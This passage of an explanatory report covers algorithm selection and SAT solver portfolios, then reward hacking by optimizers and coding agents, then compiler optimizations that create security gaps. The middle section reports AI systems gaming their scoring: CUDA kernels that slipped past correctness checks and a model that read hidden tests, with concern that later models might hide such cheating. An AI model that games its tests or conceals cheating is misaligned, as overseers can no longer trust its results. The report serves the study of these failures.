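B is the single best solver. The share of the gap that the selector closes is

(single best − selector) / (single best − virtual best) = (3,473.3 − 181.7) / (3,473.3 − 143.3),

or 98.8%. The wrong choice on the third problem hardly matters, because both solvers finish.

A selector that picked B every time would also make the right choice on two of the three problems. But it would time out on the first, and its PAR10 would be 3,476.7, slightly worse than running B without computing any features. It would close none of the gap, while the other selector closes nearly all of it with the same number of right choices, because avoiding complete failures matters more to the score than how often a selector is right.

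The performance measure also affects which solvers are worth including. In a later version of SATzilla, Xu and colleagues predicted each solver's competition score instead of its run time. This let them include more local search solvers, which they had mostly avoided because such solvers run until the time limit on unsatisfiable formulas without finding an answer. A local search solver scores zero on those formulas, so the models learn not to choose it for them. As in Rice's model, people picked the performance measure before the program learned to choose solvers.

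### Running several solvers at once

A portfolio can avoid choosing by running all its solvers at once and taking the first answer. With one processor per solver, and ignoring any slowdown from sharing a machine, the portfolio is as fast as the virtual best solver. On a single processor, n solvers that share the time equally take at most n times as long as the best of them, whereas a selector that picks one solver has no such guarantee.

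In the example, if A and B shared the time equally, the three problems would take 20, 40 and 800 seconds. The PAR10 would be 286.7, which closes 95.7% of the gap without any features or training. But if the portfolio had eight more solvers that were no help on these problems, the first two would take 100 and 200 seconds, and the third would time out because B would get only 100 of the 400 seconds it needs. The portfolio would then close only 1.2% of the gap.

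Sharing therefore works well when each problem has some solver that is very fast on it, and badly when even the best solver needs much of the available time. On the application formulas of 2012, ppfolio2012 solved 423 in the sequential track, where the 900-second limit applied to total processor time. It solved 525 in the parallel track, where it had extra processors and the limit applied to elapsed time. SATzilla solved 531 in the sequential track.

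Many portfolios combine the two approaches. SATzilla runs its pre-solvers on a short fixed schedule before it chooses a solver, and Kotthoff suggests that pre-solving may be the most widely adopted technique in the field. Pre-solving reduces the time wasted on easy problems, where computing the features could take longer than finding the answer.

### Switching inside one solver

Once SATzilla has started its chosen solver, it doesn't check whether the solver is making progress. The solver can correct some bad choices itself by restarting, which means going back to the top of the search tree. In the example with lucky and unlucky seeds, a solver that restarted with a new seed every 10 seconds would need two attempts on average, or 20 seconds. This is far less than the 198 seconds for ten copies on one processor, but it depends on knowing that 10 seconds is the right time to wait. Modern tree-search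 solvers also keep much of what they have learned about the formula when they restart, so they lose less work than if they started a fresh run.

Each restart is also a chance to change methods. The solver might have two rules for picking the next variable and want to use whichever works better on this formula. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. A common approach, called UCB, gives each rule the score

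average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of restarts so far, n is the number of times the solver has used the rule, and the reward is some measure of progress between 0 and 1. The solver uses the rule with the higher score next.

Suppose that after 100 restarts, the first rule has an average reward of 0.60 from 90 uses and the second has 0.50 from 10. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.46, so the solver tries the second rule again. Like IBM's learning query planner, the method favours the option with less data. But a bad choice of rule lasts only until the next restart, whereas the planner had to run an entire bad plan.

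The reward is a proxy for what the user wants, because a solver cannot measure how close it is to an answer. A bandit may therefore converge on a rule that earns high rewards without solving the formula sooner.

### The algorithm selection challenges

Testing a selector used to require running many solvers on many problems, which could take years of processor time. ASlib, a public library, stores the results of such runs, so researchers can look up the result of any choice a selector makes. Each of its data sets, called scenarios, lists how every algorithm did on every problem, the problems' features, and usually the time it took to compute those features.

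*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) reports on two contests that used this library. The 2015 winner, zilla, which is related to SATzilla, closed an average of 63% of the gap across 13 scenarios and three performance measures. All eight entries closed more than half, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Quadrupling the training time of another entry, AutoFolio, improved its result by only 1.5 percentage points.

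The 2017 contest used 11 scenarios, most of them new to the participants. The results were much more uneven:

| Entry | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| ASAP.v2 | 62% |
| ASAP.v3 | 60% |
| Sunny-fkvar | 57% |
| Sunny-autok | 43% |
| *Zilla | 7% |
| *Zilla (dyn) | 4% |
| AS-RF | −110% |
| AS-ASL | −151% |

A negative figure means the selector did worse than the single best solver. AS-ASL's average distance from the virtual best solver was about two and a half times the single best solver's. A corrected version of *Zilla, which ran outside the contest, closed 43% of the gap, compared with 7% for the version its developers submitted.

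Luck also affected the ranking. The organizers reran the winner, ASAP.v2, with 1,500 random seeds on a scenario where it had done extremely well. Fewer than one seed in 200 did as well as the submitted one. With a typical seed on that scenario, ASAP.v2 would have finished third overall.

The virtual best solver can be misleading if each solver has run only once per problem. Suppose two identical solvers each take 10 seconds half the time and 500 seconds otherwise. Each averages 255 seconds, but the virtual best solver, which takes the faster of the two recorded runs, averages 132.5. No selector can get that improvement on a fresh run, because the difference between the recorded times was due to chance. Lindauer and colleagues think this noise probably explains why most selectors in 2015 did no better than the single best solver on one scenario of random formulas, and they planned to remove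 that scenario from the library.

The best selectors still closed more than 60% of the gap in both years. But the contests provide little evidence that more elaborate selectors are better. In 2015, two simple methods that the organizers ran for comparison did nearly as well as the leaders, and in 2017 ASAP.v2 beat its refined successor. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) had already presented a selector that relies on the training formulas most similar to the new one, and described it as much simpler and more efficient than SATzilla.

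### The SAT Competitions of 2025 and 2026

Selectors like SATzilla no longer dominate the SAT Competition, partly because the organizers banned portfolios for several years to encourage work on individual solvers. By 2018 the organizers had a special track for portfolios.

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 entrants in the main track, which had 400 formulas and a limit of 5,000 seconds for each. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327, and Kissat-public came second with 321. AE-Kissat-MAB is a version of the solver Kissat, and "MAB" usually stands for multi-armed bandit. The ranking uses PAR-2, which works like PAR10 but counts an unsolved formula as twice the time limit.

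No single solver was best at everything in 2025 either. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 formulas, of which 173 were satisfiable and 154 unsatisfiable, while CaDiCaL solved 161 unsatisfiable ones. A selector that used AE-Kissat-MAB for every satisfiable formula and CaDiCaL for every unsatisfiable one could have solved 334, only 7 more than the winner. Choosing among all 26 solvers for each formula would have gained more, but the top solvers may now be too similar for a portfolio to gain as much as in 2012. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024) notes that Kissat won every main-track category in 2024 and that the runners-up were derived from its earlier versions.

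In the parallel track of the 2025 SAT Competition, MallobSat solved 337 of the formulas within 1,000 seconds. Its many solver threads share useful clauses that they deduce from the formula, so one thread's work can help the others, whereas the solvers in ppfolio work separately. MallobSat's developers jokingly described it as "not a portfolio solver", according to *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), a news item from their research group, SAtRes.

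The same group's report on the 2026 contest, SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), gives these results for the winners:

| Track | Winner | Processor cores | Time limit | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | satsuma-iter+kissat | 1 | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel | mallob-quick | 32 | 1,000 s | 300 |
| Cloud | mallob-quick | 800 | 200 s | 301 |

The parallel winner had up to 6.4 times as much processor time per formula as the main-track winner and solved 24 more formulas. The second-placed parallel solver solved 282. In the cloud track, mallob-quick was the only qualified entrant. It had five times as much processor time as the parallel winner and solved one more formula, but it had only a fifth of the elapsed time.

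### Who selects the selector?

A selector is itself an algorithm, and different selectors do best on different problems. This suggests using a second selector to choose among the first ones, a third to choose among those, and so on. Lindauer and colleagues calculated how much the second level could have gained in the 2017 algorithm selection competition. The best entry left open 38% of the gap between the best single solver and a perfect choice of solver for each problem. A perfect choice among all the entries for each scenario would have left 29%.

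The small example shows why there is less to gain at the second level. One selector picked A, B and A, for a PAR10 of 181.7, while another always picked B and scored 3,476.7. Choosing the better selector for each problem would give times of 15, 25 and 405 seconds, for a PAR10 of 148.3, so the second level could improve the score by at most 33.3, compared with 3,330 at the first level. But choosing the wrong selector on the first problem would cause a timeout and lose almost everything the first level had gained.

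Tornede and colleagues explain that the gap between the baseline and the ideal result shrinks for two reasons. The baseline is now the best available selector, which is much stronger than the best single solver. The ideal result also usually gets worse, because the second level can run a solver only if at least one of the selectors picks it. This decline ranged from less than 1% to more than 85%, depending on the scenario.

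They tested learning which selector to use, with seven selectors on 13 ASlib scenarios, and applied the same methods to choosing a selector as to choosing a solver. This beat the best individual selector on only four scenarios. *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (Tornede, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2020) had reported similarly mixed results.

A simple vote among the selectors, which needs no learning at the second level, worked better. In one version, each selector ranks the solvers, each solver earns points for its place in each ranking, and the solver with the most points runs. The voting methods improved the median result across scenarios by more than 40% over the best individual selector, although they did not win on every scenario. Tornede and colleagues suspect that the problem's features contain too little information to show which selector is right, and that the selectors' predictions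 contain more.

Adding levels also can't remove the need for assumptions about the problems. Kotthoff points out in a longer version of his survey that the "no free lunch" theorems would apply to selectors too. These theorems show that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Selectors can do better in practice because the problems people want to solve are not spread evenly over all possible problems. But somebody has to supply a sample of the problems people want to solve, and a selector at any level can learn only from that sample.

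Practical systems usually stop after one or two levels of selection because each new level takes time to build and may delay the answer. Choosing a solver is pointless if it takes longer than solving the problem. In SATzilla, an automatic search picked a subset of solvers before the contest, and learned models then chose one of them for each formula. Xu and colleagues made the higher-level choices themselves, including the candidate solvers, the training formulas and the time limits.

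## Do automatic optimizers exploit errors in their own scoring?

Automatic optimizers exploit errors in their scoring, raising the measured score instead of doing the task better. Researchers call this score exploitation or reward hacking. Even a plain search over a solver's settings can do it. In 2012, one such search found settings that seemed to set a new record for a SAT solver on industrial formulas, but the solver was getting some answers wrong. Language models that write whole programs have many more ways to raise a score falsely.

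### Searching for better settings

A selector such as SATzilla picks a solver for each formula. Algorithm configuration instead looks for one group of parameter settings, called a configuration, that makes a single solver do well on a set of problems. The parameters control things like how often the solver restarts. The SAT solver Riss has 214 parameters and about 10⁸⁶ possible configurations, too many to test them all.

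Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, define the task as finding the configuration θ that minimizes

c(θ, π₁) + c(θ, π₂) + … + c(θ, πₙ),

where each π is a training problem and c is the cost of solving it, usually the run time. The program that searches for θ is a configurator, and it repeats a short loop:

1. Pick a configuration and a training problem.
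2. Run the solver on that problem with those settings, up to a time limit.
3. Record the run time, or a penalty if the solver didn't finish.
4. If the configuration is doing better than the best one so far, keep it as the new best.

When the time allowed for the search runs out, the configurator returns the best configuration it has found.

Configurators differ mainly in the first step. ParamILS changes one parameter at a time and keeps the changes that help, which is how people often tune software by hand, according to *ParamILS* (2014). When no single change helps, it makes a larger random change and continues from there. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (2015) describes a version of ParamILS that tries each configuration once and uses most of its runs on the promising ones. irace draws a batch of configurations and races them against one another. SMAC builds a statistical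 model that predicts performance from the settings and uses it to decide what to try next.

Some configurators also stop slow runs early. If the best configuration so far solves every problem in 10 seconds, the configurator can stop another configuration after about 10 seconds instead of waiting for a 5,000-second limit.

None of these programs contains a description of its scorer. SMAC's model relates settings to scores but doesn't represent the timer or whether the solver's answers are right.

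### Fast settings that give wrong answers

Developers test a solver thoroughly with its default settings, but rare combinations of settings can trigger undiscovered bugs. Eggensperger and colleagues encountered crashes, wrong answers, solvers that exceeded their time or memory limits, and solvers that reported negative run times. Some of these bugs were in commercial products that took dozens of person-years to develop.

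Many solver bugs make the solver look fast. A crash ends a run early, so a configurator that minimizes run time without noticing crashes will typically find settings that crash quickly. A solver that wrongly declares a formula unsatisfiable also saves time, because it skips the rest of the search.

In the 2012 case, the researchers used a configurator to reduce the run time of Glucose, a leading SAT solver, on the industrial formulas from SAT Challenge 2012. They soon found settings that appeared to beat everything else. When they checked with Glucose's developers, they learned that the settings triggered a bug that made Glucose report some satisfiable formulas as unsatisfiable.

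Eggensperger and colleagues later reconstructed the case with 12 runs of SMAC and scored the resulting configurations on test formulas in two ways. One score counted all of Glucose's answers as correct, while the other gave the worst possible value, 3,000, to any configuration that got an answer wrong. After 300 to 3,000 seconds of searching, the typical configuration SMAC found had improved on the first score but worsened to 3,000 on the second.

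Random trial and error is enough to make an optimizer exploit errors in its scoring. Suppose one configuration in 1,000 triggers a bug that makes the solver report hard formulas as unsatisfiable after one second, and a configurator picks configurations at random. It has a 9.5% chance of trying a faulty one within 100 attempts, a 63% chance within 1,000, and a 99% chance within 5,000. It then keeps the faulty configuration, because no working one can solve hard formulas in a second. Repeating the measurement usually exposes a lucky timing, but it doesn't expose the bug, which produces the same false score every time.

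Trusting a solver to report its own run time is even riskier, because the solver then supplies its own score. One solver reported a time close to negative infinity, and errors like this can keep a configurator running forever.

The main remedy is a wrapper, a separate program that starts the solver, measures its run time, stops it at the limit and checks its answers. A wrong answer then gets a large penalty, so triggering the bug no longer improves the score. Eggensperger and colleagues also advise leaving some parameters out of the search, including the memory allowance and any setting that controls what counts as a success, because a configurator could otherwise improve the score by making the task easier.

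### Errors that don't help the optimizer

Some measurement errors only hinder the optimizer. In a published comparison of SMAC with a rival configurator, a faulty wrapper failed to stop runs at the time limit. Some runs continued for days and slowed the machine, which spoiled SMAC's later measurements. A typo in the same wrapper also counted every correct "unsatisfiable" answer as a time-out. SMAC performed badly as a result, but it could not exploit either fault.

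Other errors are too small to notice without a direct comparison. While developing SMAC, the researchers used a full file path for one configurator and a short one for another. This changed the measured run times by up to 20%, because the length of the path affected the layout of one solver's data in memory.

An optimizer can also produce misleading results when its scorer is correct, if the training sample is too small or unusual, a problem called over-tuning. With a single random seed, SMAC quickly found settings for the solver Saps that worked very well with that seed and poorly with others. In another test, the ranking of configurations on training formulas had a correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking on harder test formulas, compared with 0.99 for a well-matched pair of training and test sets. The usual defence is to keep some problems out of the search and test the final configuration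 on them.

### Letting language models write the code

A language model can write new code, so it has many more options than a configurator, which can only choose among settings that a developer has provided.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 machine-learning operations written in the programming library PyTorch. The system produced kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own for 186 of them. The median speed-up was 1.52 times on those 186 and 1.34 times on all 250. The paper reported speed-ups of more than 50 times for a few operations, and the company advertised gains of 10 to 100 times.

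The search resembled a configurator's loop, with language models proposing the candidates. The system first translated an operation into a kernel and compared its output with PyTorch's. It then prompted several models for faster versions, four at a time, and gave them up to five earlier kernels that had passed, ordered from slowest to fastest. The models could infer from this list what made kernels score well.

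Other people soon examined the kernels, and Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401* that some were bogus. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes Sakana AI's apology. The system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and it had also found other faults in the benchmark's tasks. The company had already thrown out some results because kernels had reused PyTorch's answers instead of computing their own, but fixing that problem did not remove the other faults.

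A revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested a newer version of the system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without the tasks known to have faults. Some false speed-ups reached 50 to 120 times.

A few results of this size can distort an average. If 98 kernels run 1.5 times as fast as before and 2 appear to run 80 times as fast, the average speed-up is (98 × 1.5 + 2 × 80) / 100 = 3.07, while the median is still 1.5. The faulty kernels are also the most likely to appear in a headline, because they have the highest scores.

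### Why GPU code is hard to check

KernelBench judged a kernel by comparing its output with the correct output on randomly generated inputs, which misses some errors. A kernel that is wrong on 1% of inputs will pass five random tests about 95% of the time, and if the errors occur only for arrays of a certain shape, no number of tests will catch them unless at least one uses that shape.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found this kind of gap in KernelBench. The tests didn't vary the inputs' shape or memory layout, and they accepted a kernel whose parallel threads could read results before other threads had finished writing them. The correct version needs an extra step to make the threads wait. Omitting it can save time, so a search for speed may favour the incorrect version even if the model left the step out by mistake.

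Other kernels passed without doing the intended work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes submissions that called existing library routines, contained a new kernel but never used it, or did nothing while the evaluator read a result already in memory. A timing test can't catch the last kind, because the short time it measures is accurate.

Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that tests several input shapes and starting conditions and measures speed in more than one way. Their system still found real speed-ups of up to 2.5 times on it. They also used language models to screen kernels before the hardware tests. The models detected compilation errors with 82% accuracy, memory errors with 80% and numerical errors with 73%, so the screening can save testing time but is too inaccurate to replace the tests.

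A stricter benchmark can also lower a score for reasons other than exploitation. According to the AI company Turing, the best model's kernels typically ran at 1.43 times the baseline's speed on the original benchmark, but at 0.88 times on Meta's stricter version. That version added hidden tests, but it also compared the kernels with faster, lower-precision PyTorch code, so the drop doesn't show how much of the original gain was false.

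A formal proof of correctness can cover every input that its specification describes, including those a tester would forget. A talk listed by the programming-languages conference PLDI (2026) presented verified implementations of all 100 of KernelBench's simplest tasks, written almost entirely by language models. Such proofs don't establish that a kernel is fast, and somebody still has to get the specification right.

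### Rewriting a SAT solver

SAT solving is easier to score safely because another program can check each answer. A solver can supply values that make a satisfiable formula true, or a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable.

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that relied on these checks while language models rewrote entire solvers, with tens of thousands of lines of code. It started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and changed them over 70 cycles. In each cycle, one model planned the changes and another edited the code.

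Every new version first had to compile and get through 115 easy formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer. It then ran on a larger set of formulas with known answers, and a separate program checked the values or proof behind each result. Only versions that passed both stages received a performance score, based on 400 formulas from the 2024 competition. Running all 400 took about an hour on 800 processor nodes.

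SATLUTION's developers then tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition's formulas, which had not been used in the search. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas. The competition's winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 on the same machines and 327 in the official results. The developers ran this comparison themselves, but it is good evidence that the solvers' improvements were not limited to the 2024 formulas.

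During the 70 cycles, the system discarded 11 versions that crashed on some formulas, 4 that failed validation and 9 that were much slower than before. According to Yu and colleagues, no version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

The researchers had worse results in an earlier trial, when they let the models work for 20 cycles without the written rules they later supplied, such as a ban on guessing whether a formula is satisfiable. Seven cycles failed and another eight produced much slower solvers. Some edits made a solver stop early and guess, much like the bug in Glucose, while others accidentally weakened its proofs. The answer checks rejected many of these changes, but each one wasted part of the search.

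The researchers also withheld the competition's main score, PAR-2, until after cycle 33 because they worried that the models would look for tricks to improve that score instead of making the solvers better in general.

The choice of score affected how the solvers improved, even when nothing was wrong with the measurement. When the main goal was to solve more formulas, the models concentrated on unsatisfiable ones. After the researchers added PAR-2 and more detailed timings, the models turned to solving satisfiable formulas faster.

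SATLUTION's models could propose changes to their own rules after each cycle, usually to ban something that had just failed. They could do this without rewriting the scorer, a program written by people that measured performance and turned the results into feedback.

### Somebody has to write the scorer

Google's AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop for many kinds of problems. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, uses language models to modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually supplies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adapted it to speed up encrypted computation and returned only the top-ranked correct programs to the population.

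AlphaEvolve has had considerable success. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists its uses in data-centre scheduling, circuit design, matrix multiplication and compiler-generated code. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system with a similar design that matched or beat AlphaEvolve on 5 of 9 benchmarks. This suggests that the general method works outside Google, though the comparison relies on AlphaEvolve's published results.

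Writing a good evaluator can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out the constraints and scoring needed to guide it to valid solutions. Some requirements became clear only after they had seen early results. A person solving a problem may respect such a requirement without stating it, but a search may return solutions that violate it unless the evaluator penalizes them.

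*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) predicts the same change in computer systems research, with people spending more of their time defining problems and setting directions as AI takes over more of the work of discovering and improving algorithms. If so, the people who define the problems will have much of the responsibility for keeping optimizers from exploiting the score.

### When the measurement depends on how cheating counts

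General-purpose coding agents, which can edit files and run commands, have even more ways to exploit their scoring than a system that writes one kernel. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for score exploitation, found explicit exploitation by two commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It also cites earlier work, including a 2025 report by the evaluation organization METR, that found frequent exploitation by language models working as programming agents.

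In a more recent case, cheating made a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method the task had ruled out. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

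The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had tried. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes treats exploiting a fault in the test as skill. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would raise all three estimates.

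METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend that the model was probably not far ahead of the best existing ones. It also warned that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR would be more worried if later models showed much less cheating, since they might have learned to hide it.

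### What makes exploitation more likely?

Exploitation could follow from a weaker scorer, a wider option set or a stronger optimizer. The cases differ in all three:

| System | What it can change | Main check on its results | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC with Glucose | Parameter settings | None during the original search | Faster settings gave wrong answers |
| Sakana AI's CUDA system | GPU code | Comparison with correct outputs on sample inputs | Real gains and large false speed-ups |
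| SATLUTION | A solver's whole source code | Separate checks of values and proofs | Real gains, with faulty versions discarded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Code and files in a test environment | Task tests and METR's search for cheating | Cheating made the time horizon unreliable |

Exploitation by definition requires a fault in the scoring, and the evidence suggests that this fault also has the largest effect. The Glucose reconstruction scored the same 12 searches in two ways, and apparent winners became the worst possible results once their answers were checked. In the CUDA study, leaving out the faulty tasks cut the average speed-up by more than half without any change to the optimizer.

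An optimizer with more options can exploit more kinds of faults. Changing a solver's restart interval is unlikely to expose a flaw in how the evaluator uses memory, but newly written GPU code may do so easily. Similarly, the wrapper that Eggensperger and colleagues recommend can lose track of a solver that starts a copy of itself or runs a process on another machine. Few combinations of settings would make a solver do this, but a language model could write the necessary code in a few lines. Still, a wide option set is neither necessary nor sufficient for an optimizer to exploit a fault. SMAC exploited a bug even though it could change only Glucose's settings. SATLUTION could rewrite a whole solver, but its checks caught the bad versions.

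The effect of a stronger optimizer is harder to isolate. SMAC's results with Glucose got worse as it searched for longer, so more optimization can do harm when the scorer has a fault. With SATLUTION, further search mostly produced better solvers because the checks rejected false improvements. GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate of detected cheating is at most weak evidence that more capable models exploit scores more often, because it is only one model and a model's training may matter as much as its ability. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that badly designed tasks can teach a model unintended ways to earn a high reward during training.

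*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a better design for separating these causes. It compares three leading models in five agent setups, on GPU code and general algorithms, and tests their programs on more realistic tasks that the agents can't see. If the visible score rises while the hidden one stays flat or falls, the agent is raising its score without writing better programs. This check works only while the hidden tasks stay out of the search, because an optimizer that receives their scores as feedback can start to exploit their faults too.

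## Can a correct optimization still do harm?

A correct optimization can do harm because an optimizer preserves only the behaviour its specification covers. The definition of a programming or query language covers the results a program must produce, but usually not how long the program takes, what it leaves behind in memory or how heavily it loads shared machines. An optimizer may change any of these, even if somebody was relying on them. Harm is therefore possible even when the answer is right and the speed-up is real, without a scoring fault like the one that made Glucose's wrong answers look fast.

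### The password that stays in memory

D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, describe a function that reads a password, calculates a short code from it, overwrites the password with zeros and returns the code. The overwriting is a precaution, because memory keeps its contents until a program reuses it, and a fault elsewhere in the program could expose an old password.

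An optimizing compiler may treat the function like this:

1. It finds the instructions that write zeros over the password.
2. It looks for a later instruction that reads those zeros, and finds none, because the function is about to end.
3. It concludes that the writes can't affect the result, and removes them.

Engineers call this dead store elimination. GCC, a widely used compiler, does it by default whenever optimization is on, and researchers have proved it correct by several methods. The function returns the same value slightly sooner, but the password is still in memory.

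The proofs do not cover this problem because they model the program but not the machine that runs it. In the usual mathematical model, a function's variables cease to exist when the function returns, but on a real machine their values can remain in memory.

D'Silva and colleagues make this precise in terms of what an observer can see. Suppose one program sets x to 5 and y to x + 1, while another sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. An observer who sees only the final value of y finds 6 both times and can't tell the programs apart, but one who also sees x can. A correctness proof shows that two programs look the same to somebody who sees only what the language defines, but an attacker may see more.

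Other standard optimizations have similar effects. A compiler often copies a short function's instructions into the function that calls it, to save the time a call takes. The short function's variables may then stay in memory for as long as the calling function runs. A compiler may also move an instruction ahead of a check if the program usually needs the instruction's result. If the instruction loads a secret and the check is for permission, the secret is loaded into memory even when the program lacks permission.

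Turning off all optimization would avoid these problems, but D'Silva and colleagues cite a roughly fivefold slowdown. Programmers can instead mark particular variables so that the compiler doesn't optimize them, but they often misuse this marking, and some compilers have implemented it incorrectly.

Checking afterwards whether the compiler has introduced a leak is also difficult. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that a program can check in polynomial time whether removing dead stores preserved the results. Checking whether the removal created a new leak is PSPACE-hard even for finite-state programs, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For programs in general the problem is undecidable, so no method can always give the right answer. Deng and Namjoshi instead proposed an efficient but cautious way to remove dead stores, which may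 keep some that were safe to remove. They also showed that for several other optimizations, security does follow from correctness.

The password example leaves the answer unchanged, so it passes the first of the four tests for a bounded and benign optimizer. But it fails the third because it does harm elsewhere.

### The check that disappears

A compiler can also remove a safety check because the language doesn't define what should happen in the case the check is meant to catch.

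An ordinary signed integer in C usually has 32 bits, so it can't exceed 2,147,483,647. On most processors, adding 100 to 2,147,483,600 wraps round to −2,147,483,596. A programmer who knows this might check whether x + 100 is smaller than x to detect wrapping.

A C programmer might try to catch integer overflow by testing whether x + 100 is less than x. But the C standard leaves such an overflow undefined, and a compiler may assume that undefined cases never happen. Without overflow, x + 100 is always larger than x, so the compiler deletes the test. The program then accepts the large numbers that the programmer wanted to reject. The safe version tests whether x is above 2,147,483,547 before adding anything.

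*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) calls this "unstable code" and reports a test of six such checks on 12 compilers. Every compiler removed at least one check. The compilers also became more aggressive over time. GCC removed one of the six checks in its 2001 version, two in 2006, three in 2007 and five in 2013.

One of the six came from a real vulnerability in the Linux kernel. The code used a pointer, which holds a memory address, and only afterwards checked whether the pointer was null. Using a null pointer is undefined in C, so GCC treated this one as non-null and removed the check. The optimization turned the programmer's small mistake into a bug that attackers could exploit.

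To find out how common unstable code was, Wang and colleagues wrote a tool that simplifies a program twice, first without assuming that undefined cases never happen and then with that assumption. Code that disappears only the second time is unstable. The tool found unstable code in 3,471 of the 8,575 Debian Linux packages that contained C or C++ code. The researchers also studied some systems more closely, and the developers of those systems confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs, including 32 in the Linux kernel.

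The 3,471 packages were not all vulnerable. The tool's 68 reports on PostgreSQL show how much the reported problems vary in seriousness. The developers promptly fixed 9 of them. Another 29 were checks that at least one existing compiler removed, and 26 were "time bombs", Wang and colleagues' term for checks that no compiler they tested removed but a future one might. The last 4 were redundant checks that a compiler could safely delete.

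PostgreSQL's developers wrote one of the time bombs while fixing another bug. A particular division could crash the database, and Wang and colleagues sent a simple correction. The developers used their own check instead, which also depended on an undefined case. It worked only because no compiler in the study could remove it, so a compiler with better optimization could break it without any change to PostgreSQL.

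Whether these removals pass the first test depends on who defines the answer. Under the C standard, a program that overflows has no correct answer for the compiler to preserve, but the programmer had a definite answer in mind and didn't get it. *Silent Bugs Matter*, a study by Xu, Lu and colleagues of security bugs that compilers introduce, describes the same disagreement between compiler developers, who expect users to know the language's rules in full, and users, who may assume that secure source code will stay secure.

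Compiler writers have a reasonable case, since many valuable optimizations depend on these assumptions. But Wang and colleagues point out that a programmer who writes an overflow check is unlikely to want it deleted, and that a compiler could at least warn the programmer. GCC has settings that turn off some of the assumptions, but the resulting code is slower.

The problem persists. *CISB-Bench* (2026), a data set of security bugs introduced by compilers, includes cases where optimization removed instructions added by bug-detection tools or code that erases secrets. It also explains that such bugs are hard to count because the evidence for one bug may be spread over an issue report, an old compiler version, a patch and several test programs, some of which no longer show the fault.

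### Leaks through timing

How long a program takes can reveal what it was doing, so programmers who write encryption software try to make it take the same time whatever the secret key is. D'Silva and colleagues give an example with two branches that do the same amount of arithmetic. One branch calculates the same value three times, so the compiler changes it to calculate the value only once. Both branches still give the right result, but one is now faster, and somebody who can time the program may learn which branch it took. Some programmers avoid this by writing such code in the processor's own instructions, which compilers usually don't change.

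Processors can leak secrets in a similar way, because they also act on predictions. While a processor waits for data from memory, it predicts which branch the program will take and starts work on it. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, so the program's output is still correct. But the discarded work may have brought data into the cache, a small, fast memory, and the processor doesn't undo that. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that infer secrets from these traces by timing later memory accesses. The attacks need no fault in the program's logic. Like the compiler optimizations that leak secrets through timing, this use of prediction passes the first test and fails the third.

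### Compilers that run strangers' code

A JIT compiler in a web browser compiles code from any site the user visits, including code written to attack the browser. If the compiler wrongly omits a guard that checks one of its assumptions, a hostile script may be able to reach memory it shouldn't have access to. This is an ordinary bug, and it fails the first test because the compiled code does something the original program doesn't. It also fails the third test when an attacker exploits the bug.

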